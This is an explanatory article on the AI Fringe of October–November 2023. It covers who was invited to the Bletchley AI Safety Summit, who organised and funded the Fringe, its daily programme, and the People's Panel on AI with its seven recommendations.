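# The AI Fringe of 2023: a parallel forum to the Bletchley summit, or a substitute for access to it?

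## Who was invited to the Bletchley summit, and who was left out?

The AI Fringe was a week of public events about artificial intelligence, held mainly at the British Library in London from 30 October to 3 November 2023. Its organisers described it as a complement to the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November (AI Fringe, 2023). The summit was open only to about 100 invited guests, and many people who were not invited objected that the government had chosen too narrowly. Judging whether the Fringe remedied that narrowness or only consoled those left out requires first looking at who was invited to Bletchley.

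### The summit and its subject

The summit focused on frontier AI. The UK Government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It singled out two dangers, which were misuse, such as using a model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with human values and intentions.

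On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint text, published by the UK Government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, resolved to study the risks together and planned to meet again in 2024. The declaration contains no binding rules. They also agreed that governments, companies, academia and civil society would need to work together. Most of the argument about the guest list concerned civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business, such as charities, unions, rights groups and campaigns.

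### The guest list

For most of October, nobody outside government could check who was going to the summit. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) complained on 23 October, nine days before the summit, that it was unclear who would attend and that there was seemingly no way to find out. *Data Policy Digest*, the newsletter of Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, mentioned a delayed freedom of information request. The UK Government added a list of confirmed attendees to its summit pages on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, according to the update log of *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

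That list, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names organisations and not people. Counting its entries gives the following.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments other than the UK | 27 | United States, China, India, Kenya, Ukraine |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Tencent, techUK |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | University of Oxford, Royal Society, Ada Lovelace Institute |
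| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, OECD, European Commission |

The total is 120, so "about 100" was a loose limit. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* put the attendance at about 150. The list is also not an exact record of who came. Chile is named in the Bletchley Declaration but is not on the list, while New Zealand is on the list but joined the declaration only in October 2024. Later in November 2023, the government was asked in a parliamentary question to publish both the invitation list and the attendance list. Saqib Bhatti, replying for the technology department, described the attendees by category and said that the government had "engaged widely" beforehand (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

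The government put academia and civil society under one heading, which is the largest group in the table. Seventeen of its 46 entries are universities or parts of universities. Eleven more are research institutes, learned academies, research programmes and public bodies, including the Alan Turing Institute and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The remaining entries, about 18, are charities, think tanks, campaign groups and funders, and they make up about 15 per cent of the whole list. The exact figure depends on how one classifies a few borderline cases.

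These 18 differed in outlook. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Mozilla Foundation work largely on the effects of AI systems already in use. The Centre for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI were closer to the summit's concern with extreme risks. The list includes no trade unions and omits large human rights organisations such as Amnesty International and Liberty. The African Commission and the National University of Córdoba are the only members of the academic and civil-society group from Africa and Latin America.

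Late notice may explain part of this. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), participants from outside government learned a month or less before the summit that they would be attending, when UK visas took three weeks on average. A researcher in Nairobi without a travel budget would have had little chance of arranging the trip in time.

UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 organisations had their headquarters in the United States and that 34 were technology companies. Like charities and unions, some companies were left out. In The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), Victor Botev of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai and the venture capitalist Ekaterina Almasque both objected that the summit had excluded smaller AI companies.

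### The government's answer

Ministers and officials defended the summit's small size on two grounds, the venue and the need for focus. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) quotes Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, as writing that a small venue and a tightly focused meeting meant "very tough decisions about invitations". Clifford added that the only companies invited would be those building the most powerful models, and that the purpose was to scrutinise them. In UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, called the size restriction a "downside of Bletchley Park" but said it had imposed discipline on attendance and agenda.

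The small building explains the cap on numbers, but not how the government allocated the places. The published list fits Clifford's rule for companies rather badly. It includes the security consultancy Trail of Bits, the defence start-up Helsing, Sony, Salesforce, the trade association techUK and the Omidyar Group, none of which was known in 2023 for building the most powerful models. Since the government found room for these organisations, it could presumably have found room for a union federation.

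The government gave a more substantial reason for leaving wider harms off the main agenda. It accepted that AI could spread misinformation, entrench discrimination and automate many jobs, but argued that existing processes were better places to address those problems. Internationally, these were the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and at home, the work that followed its white paper on AI regulation. It said a summit on frontier AI would fill a gap and avoid duplication. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* quoted a related argument from a speech by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 26 October. Sunak said that extreme risks were nothing to lose sleep over yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about.

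By the government's account, the guest list followed from the summit's subject. Baroness O'Grady, a former head of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), asked in a written question whether the summit would cover risks to workers and whether the TUC would be invited. Camrose began his answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, with the summit's focus on "frontier risks posed by the most advanced AI systems".

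For everybody else there was the "road to the summit", a series of four official events with partner organisations:

- 11 October, the Alan Turing Institute, on UK strengths in AI safety and international collaboration
- 12 October, the British Academy, on AI for the public good
- 17 October, techUK, on opportunities, risks and existing solutions in the technology sector
- 25 October, the Royal Society, on AI safety risks across the scientific disciplines

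Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also held a roundtable with civil-society groups and answered questions from the public on LinkedIn, and Clifford took questions on X. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) counts 24 events in this outreach, with ministers at most of them and hundreds of participants. It presents them as a response to the fact that "attendance at the Summit itself is limited".

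The government had promised that the results of the four workshops would feed directly into its planning. But it had published an outline programme in the week before 23 October, and UKTN reported that invitations had gone out by then, so the Royal Society's workshop on 25 October came too late to affect either. All four hosts had places at the summit anyway. The British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* describes the academy's session as a private roundtable. The official summary attributes no view to any named participant, and it mentions business, charity, media and research representatives but not trade unions.

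Better evidence of outside influence comes from earlier in the year. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* that the original proposal was very much about existential risk and biosecurity. He said the government broadened it to include matters such as misinformation as feedback came in over the summer. The final agenda, in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme*, had a session on election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Outside comments apparently changed the agenda somewhat, but there is no sign that they affected who was invited.

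### The open letter of 30 October

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the event "a missed opportunity". The TUC, a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members, coordinated the letter with Connected by Data and with Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online.

Most of the people represented by the letter's signatories were union members. The union signatories included the American AFL-CIO, the European Trade Union Confederation and the International Trade Union Confederation, which Computer Weekly said represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Article 19, Access Now, the Open Data Institute and Mozilla also signed. Some of the individual signatories had advised the government. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired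 its AI Council, and the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence had been interim chair of the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Ministers had disbanded that board in September.

The signatories complained that the "communities and workers most affected by AI" had been marginalised and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They also thought the agenda focused too much on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They contrasted those risks with harms that people were already suffering: dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans based on identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and artists and small businesses losing out to a handful of large companies.

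The complaint about the guest list can be accepted without the complaint about the topic. Somebody who thinks frontier AI was the right subject for a first summit could still want unions there, since the programme had a session on what such systems would do to society. Inviting a more varied group need not have changed the agenda. In its reply, the government treated the choice of guests as a consequence of the choice of topic. The signatories linked the two differently, arguing that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". On that argument, people with experience of those harms are relevant to frontier safety as well.

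The attendee list came out a day after the letter, so the signatories wrote without it. The list fully supports their complaint about organised labour. On civil society in general, it supports the letter's careful wording better than some of the comments around it. The letter's phrase "selective and limited" fairly describes 18 places in 120. In the accompanying press release, Abby Burke of Open Rights Group went further, saying the government had "excluded" people experiencing harms along with "other critical expert and activist voices". But several of the government's sharpest critics were on the list, and two of them, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, had signed the letter.

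The signatories asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for a wide range of experts and for the communities most exposed to harm. They wanted this at the summit and in the work that would follow it, and did not ask for a separate event.

The letter criticises only the summit and does not mention the AI Fringe. Its coordinators supported other events around the summit. A few days before the letter appeared, Connected by Data's newsletter recommended the Fringe to "those not heading to Bletchley". Cantwell-Corn adds in the press release *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that all three coordinating organisations would speak at the AI and Society Forum, a separate civil-society gathering in London on 31 October.

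### Complaints from inside the room

Some attendees made much the same objection. After the countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a group of civil-society participants released a joint statement, available as the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*. The signatories were seven organisations (the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK) and five individual researchers, including Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Marietje Schaake of Stanford. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a think tank on extreme risks, so the statement had support beyond the groups that thought the summit had picked the wrong subject.

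Most of the statement is about regulation. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws and require independent testing of AI systems, and they warned against letting companies assess themselves. Towards the end, they wrote that only "a small subset of civil society actors" working on AI had been invited, so theirs were the views of "a limited few" who could not speak for all the communities that AI affects. They asked governments to bring in more voices, particularly from outside the Global North. By contrast, the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the discussion at the two-day summit "broad and inclusive".

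Exclusion from Bletchley was therefore a matter of degree. Unions had no place, and civil society had a few, which the people who held them publicly said were not enough. A place was still worth having. Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now, attended both days and on the second warned an audience of government leaders and AI company executives about the power of a handful of companies (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*), whereas the TUC had to make its case to Sunak by letter.

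## Who ran and backed the AI Fringe, and what happened there?

The government chose the guests for Bletchley, while Milltown Partners, a private consultancy, organised the AI Fringe. Milltown advises companies and prominent individuals on communications and public policy. Gina Neff, who directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, spoke at the Fringe and wrote a daily account of the week. Her *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) calls Milltown "the company who organised the Fringe" and describes Aidan Peppin, a member of its staff, as one of the forces behind it. Milltown has kept using the name. The Fringe returned for half a day on 5 June 2024 to complement the AI Seoul Summit, according to AIhub's *AI Fringe 2024* (2024). Milltown Partners' *AI Fringe x techUK*, an invitation to a later debrief on the India AI Impact Summit, still lists the firm as organiser.

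### The organisers

On its website, Milltown Partners offers help with "navigating public policy and regulatory debates to protect and grow businesses". It also offers to protect a client's "licence to operate", the public and political acceptance a company needs to stay in business. The firm presumably has its own reasons for bringing ministers, regulators and technology companies together.

The website mentions "established and emerging technology companies" among its clients but doesn't name them, and it is hard to tell whether any were AI developers in autumn 2023. The available client lists are later and come from a Brussels directory of public affairs firms. BestinBrussels' *Milltown Partners* (2025) gives the key clients for 2025/26 as Dropbox, Intuit, Indeed, Trustpilot and Nextdoor, none of which is an AI laboratory. BestinBrussels' *Milltown Partners* (2026) drops Intuit and Nextdoor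 and adds Lyft, Mozilla and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Mozilla was a Fringe partner, but these entries are too late to show that it was a client during the event.

The international law firm Clifford Chance wrote in its *Tech Policy Horizon Scanner* on 30 September 2023, "We are organising an AI Fringe". It named as partners Milltown, Google DeepMind and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes large technology companies. Clifford Chance and Milltown had recently published a joint report on what the public expects of companies that develop and use AI, for which they ran focus groups in the United States, the UK and Germany.

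It is unclear how much of the organising Google DeepMind did. The law firm's announcement does not describe the company's role, and the Fringe's own list includes it as one of 24 partners. Its involvement matters because it was also a guest at Bletchley and one of the companies the summit was supposed to scrutinise.

Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies, calls itself a "proud founding partner" of the Fringe in its article *The first AI Fringe* (2023). The article also calls OpenAI, another guest at the summit, "our partner". In it, Faculty co-founder Angie Ma said that the government was right to concentrate on the risks from the newest systems, and that a summit of this kind could include only a limited number of people. She wanted the Fringe to make space for everyone else with something to contribute. Faculty, at least, did not see the event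 as a protest against the summit's agenda or guest list.

### The partners and the money

*Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a 2024 paper by the AI Fringe, lists 24 partners without sorting them by type. They divide roughly as follows.

| Group | Number | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, including trade bodies | 12 | Accenture, Barclays, Bureau Bureau, Clifford Chance, Faculty, Ginkgo Bioworks, Google DeepMind, Milltown Partners, Phoenix Court, Startup Coalition, techUK, Workday |
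| Civil society | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Center for Democracy & Technology, Colorintech, Institute for the Future of Work, Mozilla, Open Data Institute, Partnership on AI |
| Academia and professional bodies | 5 | Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, British Standards Institution, Responsible AI UK, Royal Academy of Engineering |

Industry therefore supplied half of the partners, though some of the classifications are debatable. Counting the Partnership on AI as an industry body, because of its corporate members, would give 13 partners from industry and six from civil society. The classifications of Bureau Bureau and Phoenix Court are also less certain than the rest.

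The civil-society partners were mostly research and policy organisations. They included no trade unions and none of the large human rights groups, such as Amnesty International and Liberty, that signed the open letter to Sunak, although Mozilla and the Open Data Institute, both partners, had signed it. At least eight of the 24 partners also had places at Bletchley, among them techUK, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British Academy and Google DeepMind. Judged by its backers, the Fringe was not mainly a gathering of organisations left out of the summit.

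The list does not include every contributor. It omits Connected by Data, which ran the People's Panel on AI during the week and helped edit the paper in which the list appears.

The paper also does not identify who paid for the event. It gives no funding amounts, total cost or attendance figure, and it does not separate partners who gave money from those who gave staff time, speakers or publicity. The session listing in OpenUK's *AI Fringe* (2023) marks registration as free, so ticket sales almost certainly did not cover the cost of five days at the British Library. Some of the partners presumably paid for it, but Faculty's phrase "founding partner" does not show whether Faculty was one of them.

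### Goals and independence

The organisers wanted to get companies, academics and civil society discussing safe and beneficial AI together, to give a platform to all communities, "including those historically underrepresented", and to improve understanding of AI "so organisations can harness its benefits". The last goal is as much about adopting AI as about making it safe, which suited partners such as Accenture and Workday that sell technology or advice about it.

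The Fringe also aimed to showcase "the UK's thriving ecosystem", according to the foreword to the AI Fringe paper. Some academic partners had similar hopes. Sana Khareghani, policy lead of the research programme Responsible AI UK and a former head of the government's Office for AI, wanted the Fringe to show the world the kind of work the programme does (King's College London's *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts* (2023)).

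The paper also states that the Fringe "was a separate event to the AI Safety Summit". Smith (2023), in *AI Fringe*, an article for the news site AIhub, describes it more strongly as "run completely independently".

This seems a fair description of who organised the week. The Fringe had its own venue and programme, and registration was open. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, Donelan, the technology secretary, thanked Milltown Partners for putting on the events and claimed no credit for her department.

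The government was nevertheless prominent on stage. In Monday's opening speech, Donelan promoted £100 million of spending on AI in health, defended the government's attention to frontier risks, and presented its planned AI Safety Institute. She then called events like the Fringe "absolutely crucial" for ensuring "the voices of broader society are heard loud and clear". Matt Clifford, who had defended the summit's small guest list, took part in Friday's closing panels, as did Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser.

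Donelan's speech shows that the Fringe was useful to the government. She could point to it as the place where wider society was having its say, in the same week that her department was answering complaints about who could come to Bletchley. Ministers often speak at events they do not control, though, and anybody hoping to influence policy would want them there. From the opposition, the Labour MP Harriet Harman spoke on Monday and Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, on Friday.

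The organisers claimed to be independent of the summit, but not of the companies attending it. Google DeepMind helped to organise the Fringe and also had a place at Bletchley. On Tuesday evening, Donelan and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave speeches at Google DeepMind's headquarters during what Neff calls "the afterparty". On Thursday, Google DeepMind's head of policy and a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures invited a small group of people from the summit and the Fringe to dinner. There Neff met Peppin of Milltown, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who was at the summit. These evenings gave some Fringe participants informal access to people from Bletchley.

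### Five days at the British Library

The main programme took place in the library's Knowledge Centre on Euston Road while the library was suffering a cyberattack. Smith lists each day's theme, and Connected by Data's newsletter has the fullest record of sessions and speakers.

**Monday 30 October, "AI for everyone".** A general discussion of AI and society followed Donelan's speech, and then a panel discussed "successfully navigating the AI hype cycle". The panel members were Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty; Shaheen Sayed, who ran Accenture in the UK, Ireland and Africa; the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz; and John Thornhill of the Financial Times. Warner and Sayed both came from partner companies. Warner had argued in Faculty's preview that narrow systems, such as those that forecast when hospital patients will go home, are safer than general ones and usually more useful to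 the organisations that buy them.

The afternoon sessions were about inclusion. Harman joined Linda Bonyo, the founder of the African legal organisation Lawyers Hub, and Adrian Joseph, a board member of the insurer Direct Line, to discuss how to prevent AI from "perpetuating privilege and widening gaps in society". According to Neff, Bonyo also said that African lawyers have trouble getting visas to attend such discussions. Harman also gave a keynote on "designing for the margins".

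Martha Lane Fox hosted a later session in which members of Responsible AI UK reported on consultations they had held in different parts of the UK. Neff, who leads the programme's strategy group, concluded that discussions of responsible AI risk ignoring regional economies. Lane Fox described meetings in Doncaster that showed how unevenly prepared the country was.

**Tuesday 31 October, "Defining AI safety in practice".** On the eve of the summit, Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave a keynote on what AI safety means. A panel discussed the same question and what AI could learn from existing systems of safety regulation, including how they earn trust by managing a broad range of risks, "not just the most extreme", as Smith puts it. This discussion was the closest the programme came to directly challenging the summit's emphasis on frontier AI. Other sessions covered technical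 standards and how to evaluate AI systems, and Andy Parsons of Adobe gave a keynote on verifying where content comes from.

Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister and then Meta's president of global affairs, appeared in a fireside chat entitled "Why we need this conversation". Meta was on the Bletchley guest list, so the Fringe also gave a platform to people who already had one. In another session the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt spoke with Chloe Smith, a Conservative MP who had stood in for Donelan as technology secretary earlier that year. Shadbolt said of frontier models that "there is nothing at home in the circuits" and that they would not become conscious. He also argued that AI's complexity, which could reach across public services, made it necessary to teach children a new kind of digital civics (Neff).

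**Wednesday 1 November, "AI, biology, people, culture and climate".** As the summit opened, the Fringe moved on to particular uses of AI. Discussions covered the creative industries, biotechnology, climate and how to involve the public meaningfully in governing AI. Marcus Bokkerink, then chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, gave a keynote on consumers and competition. Anna Marie Wagner of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company and Fringe partner, gave another on the history of DNA.

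**Thursday 2 November, "Work, safety, law and democracy".** The day began with work. A panel chaired by Anne-Marie Imafidon, founder of the charity Stemettes, discussed how AI would change the skills people need over the next decade and how far regions differ in their readiness. Wilson Wong of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, said that people and companies were asking themselves "Is all of this up to me?" (Neff). Chloe Smith returned for a fireside chat with Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, and another panel discussed the shortage of AI skills.

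The announcement *AI Fringe Day 4* (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2023) lists ten speakers for the sessions on work. They include an MP and people from research institutes, charities, Lloyds Banking Group, Faculty and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, but nobody from a trade union. Unions had no place at Bletchley either. Their absence from this line-up is a notable gap in a programme that aimed to broaden the debate, since unions had coordinated and signed the best-known complaint about the summit.

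The Fringe later hosted a panel of UK regulators. DRCF (2023), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's announcement, lists the forum's chief executive, Kate Jones, with officials from the Competition and Markets Authority, Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office. The government had told its critics that existing processes were the right place to deal with harms such as discrimination, and the panel let the Fringe's audience hear from people who would have to do much of that work.

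Other sessions dealt with elections and misinformation, and with fairness and bias in the law. In a half-hour conversation, Peter Cihon of GitHub and Amanda Brock of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, discussed the benefits of openly released AI models and who should be liable when they cause harm.

**Friday 3 November, "What next for AI?"** After the summit ended, some of its participants joined the closing panels at the British Library. The speakers included Clifford, McLean, Kyle, officials from the UK and US governments, and Bonyo, who had also spoken on Monday. Bennett and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, spoke as summit attendees. Both came from organisations that were Fringe partners and summit guests. Most of Thursday's business at Bletchley had taken place behind closed doors, so speakers who had attended were the Fringe audience's best chance of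 hearing about it first-hand. The People's Panel also gave its verdict on the week.

### Attending, watching and events elsewhere

Members of the public could register to attend in person or follow online. The DRCF announcement promised a livestream of every session and recordings on YouTube, and by 6 November Smith was directing readers to recordings from all five days. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) contrasted this openness with the summit's guest list of 100. The difference was large for people who wanted to listen, and the recordings helped those who could not spend a weekday in London, where Thursday's programme ran from 8.30 am to 4.30 pm. Unlike online viewers, people who attended in person could also talk between sessions, and Neff describes conversations with a master's student, a consultant and a standards specialist.

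A free ticket did not include a place on a panel. The organisers and their partners chose the speakers, who were mostly executives, academics, politicians, officials and the heads of charities and research institutes. Members of the public attended mainly as audience, apart from the 11 people on the People's Panel.

The Fringe also lent its name and publicity to events that other organisations ran. Donelan mentioned events in Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol and Edinburgh. On Wednesday, the Institute for the Future of Work and Warwick Business School held a separate future-of-work programme called "Making the Future Work". Neff, who chaired the first session, describes an audience of academics, policymakers, regional representatives, businesses, civil society and workers interested in AI's effects on their jobs. The speakers examined how automated systems were already changing work and warned that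 unevenly shared benefits could deepen existing inequalities.

A less formal event was a FuturePub evening at a ping-pong club in Farringdon, part of a regular series run by Digital Science, a research technology company. It featured five-minute talks on subjects such as fact-checking, help for refugees seeking work and the rules a medical publisher was setting for its own use of language models. Digital Science's *FuturePub London* reports that all 250 tickets went in advance and about 180 people came, a record for the series. The company credited the AI Fringe with raising the evening's profile and attracting newcomers.

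## What did the Fringe produce, and did it reach decision-makers?

The Fringe produced two outputs addressed to policymakers. On 3 November 2023 the People's Panel on AI, a small group of randomly selected members of the public, presented seven recommendations after following the Fringe and the summit for four days. *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a paper published on 26 February 2024, has chapters on the views of academia, civil society, industry and the panel.

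The panel is the better test of whether the Fringe brought in anyone new. Most of the week's speakers already had a platform through their work, while the panel included retired engineers, carers and tearoom owners.

### Why Connected by Data set up the panel

The panel and the open letter to Sunak were Connected by Data's two big projects in summit week. Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* describes the panel as partly a response to the summit's narrow sectoral focus. Jeni Tennison, the organisation's executive director, and Tim Davies, its research and practice director, gave a broader reason in *Let's give people power over AI*. They wrote that when people hear that only AI's creators understand it, the creators get to set the terms for its use and regulation. They argued that the people a technology affects should have the authority to make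 ethical decisions about it, not those who sell or install it.

The organisers chose a deliberative mini-public, a group selected by lot to reflect the population, which hears evidence, discusses it and reports its conclusions. They wanted to know what people would think after time to learn and argue, whereas a survey records what people think when asked. Davies (2023) said in *People's Panel on AI* that this approach would dig deeper than polling. The drawback is that a dozen people are too few to show what percentage of the country holds a view.

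The organisers also thought the government had left a gap. Davies pointed out in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (2023) that the official programme had involved few, if any, direct discussions with members of the public. In its summary of pre-summit engagement, the UK Government thanked business leaders, academics and "voices of civil society", and said their views had helped shape the discussions at Bletchley. The summary also reported a worry that public scepticism and fear were holding back the adoption of AI.

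The Mozilla Foundation was the panel's main funder, with further money from the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, based at Cambridge, and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public. Hopkins Van Mil, a social research firm, facilitated the discussions. Connected by Data (2024) says the panel cost a small share of what an event like the Fringe does, but gives no figure. The panel was to assess the Fringe, but its advisory group included Lex Harrison of Milltown Partners, which organised the Fringe, and Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a Fringe partner.

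### Twelve recruited, eleven taking part

The Sortition Foundation, which selects people by lot for exercises like this one, sent details to people who had signed up to hear about such opportunities. More than 490 expressed an interest. The foundation chose 12 of them by stratified random sampling, which keeps the mix of members close to set targets. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, describes an even gender split, ages from 22 to 70, ethnic diversity broadly matching the UK population, and a spread of rural and urban areas. The foundation also considered local deprivation and how much people already knew about AI.

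The lottery therefore drew only from volunteers who had joined a list and then answered an invitation about AI. The members all came from England, although the Kavli Centre's account (KCESP) describes them as being from across the UK.

Accounts of the panel differ on whether it had 12 members or 11. Twelve people attended the first meeting, a two-hour Zoom session on 25 October. On 3 November, Davies thanked 11 members by name, and the same 11 names appear in the *Perspectives* paper. One person seems to have dropped out in between, but the organisers do not say why. They kept using a standard description with the number 12 in their daily bulletins, which probably explains why that figure still appears elsewhere.

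### Four days in London

The project took six weeks from design to delivery. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had worried that this was too fast for proper deliberation, but said afterwards that no principles had been "thrown out with the speed".

On Tuesday 31 October, the members began with AI they already knew, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. They then went to the British Library to hear Nick Clegg of Meta and the session with Nigel Shadbolt and Chloe Smith. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation helped them reflect on what they had heard.

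On Wednesday the members tried out ChatGPT, which gave Boris Johnson as the prime minister as of its last update in January 2022. Several had not realised that such a model is trained on data collected up to a certain date and has no live knowledge. They also talked one-to-one with scientists at the Kavli Centre's Hopes and Fears Lab. At the Fringe session on public voice, members asked the speakers whether they should start from what is good for society instead of from the technology. That evening the members drew up their own questions to start from, including how they wanted to work and travel (Davies, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, 2023).

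On Thursday the panel members watched recordings from Bletchley in which the summit's working groups reported their conclusions. They then questioned four experts about who should do what in governing AI, including Katie Arthur of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for the summit. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) says the members were offering informed views on governance after about six hours of discussion. They finished the day by writing a "postcard from the future", imagining 2028 if AI had gone well. Their hopes included cancer research, better crop rotation and less time in front of screens.

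The members spent Friday morning reviewing the week and agreeing their recommendations, which they presented at 1.30 pm at Friends House on Euston Road. They were glad to have heard about jobs, education, elections and the creative industries, and they welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's attention to safety. They wanted more on climate, the power of technologists, the harm AI was already doing through social media, and how citizens should be involved. They also wanted practical safety systems for AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction". The members were therefore concerned about both present harms and extreme risks, although much of the argument around the summit assumed people had to choose between them. Their review covered the summit and the Fringe together, so most of it is not a judgement on either event alone. Their criticism on climate does apply to the Fringe specifically,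 because they had found the examples they heard there very limited.

### The seven recommendations

The recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, sets out in full, were in outline:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens and independent experts as well as governments, and brings the Global South into cooperation on regulation.
2. A UK system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions.
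3. Awareness raising about AI's risks and opportunities at school, at home, at work and in the community.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training that employers might help to fund through a dedicated tax.
5. A continuing national conversation about AI, with the People's Panel kept on as part of it.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

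The second recommendation asks that citizens work with the government on decisions, rather than only being consulted, using evidence from scientists, companies, academics and civil society. The panel's members called for a continuing national conversation that would keep the panel on, comparing themselves to jurors, whom the state already trusts with decisions that change lives.

The least obvious idea is the flight recorder, modelled on the aircraft black box, which records what happens on board and is normally consulted only after something goes wrong. The members wanted developers to keep a similar record for AI models. This would protect the developers' intellectual property in ordinary times, but the record would become available after a failure. The members left open what developers would have to record and who would decide that a failure was serious enough to release it. They also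 said the record could be "shared openly". The *Perspectives* paper describes a narrower arrangement, a tamper-proof audit trail for investigators and inquiries when the public interest requires it.

The panel also discussed red lines. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) lists AI that increases inequality or division, profiling that undermines equality, abuse of personal data, and the replacement of people in critical roles such as judges and jurors.

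### The evaluation

Connected by Data brought in an independent evaluator, and the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for the evaluation. The institute also supported the panel, sat on its advisory group and was a Fringe partner.

The evaluator observed the project during the week, and the organisers wanted advice that would help them adjust as it went along. Davies also asked readers of the daily bulletins to fill in the evaluator's anonymous survey, though people who subscribe to bulletins about a citizens' panel probably think better of such panels than most people do. On Thursday, the day before the panel agreed its recommendations, the evaluator said that the project was "pushing the boundaries of public deliberation" and praised the energy and adaptability of the team and the members. These comments were therefore about how the project ran, not its influence.

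Other evidence of what the members gained comes mostly from the members themselves and the people who ran the panel. Tennison and Davies say members were mainly fearful at first but grew more hopeful as they learned what AI could not do. One facilitator reported that several left with fewer fears and more confidence about challenging uses of AI that worked against them. One member was "still on the fence", though with different hopes and concerns. Another, Janet Wiegold, called the experience exhausting and described people waking at 3 am to write down questions for the next day. She also recalled someone suggesting in a session that ordinary citizens cannot understand AI.

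These accounts are believable, but the organisers chose which ones to publish and slightly overstated the change. The *Perspectives* paper says the members knew little about AI at the start of the week, but the Sortition Foundation had deliberately included some who felt confident explaining how it works.

### The *Perspectives* paper

The Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data, Faculty, Milltown Partners and Responsible AI UK edited the paper. Each sector compiled its own chapter on regulation, skills and adoption. Responsible AI UK worked on the academic chapter with the Alan Turing Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute edited the civil-society chapter using the views of six organisations, including itself, Connected by Data and the Open Data Institute. Faculty edited the industry chapter, which does not name the companies that contributed. Connected by Data edited the panel's chapter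 using the members' discussions.

The AI Fringe presents each chapter as a consensus within one group, not as a consensus between groups or the views of any single organisation. This made it easier to publish rival positions side by side, but it also means that a minister could not use the paper to hold a particular company to anything. Contributors also used the paper to press positions on bills and policies of the day, so it is not simply a record of what people said at the British Library.

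Civil society and industry agreed on a fair amount. Both wanted international standards, more training, wider public involvement, and regulators with enough money, skill and authority. Both also thought policymakers should pay attention to AI's present effects. The industry contributors complained that talk of exceptional future scenarios drew attention away from AI's effects on daily life, a criticism close to the one the open letter's signatories had made of the summit. The industry contributors also wanted people to have a practical right of redress when an AI decision affects them.

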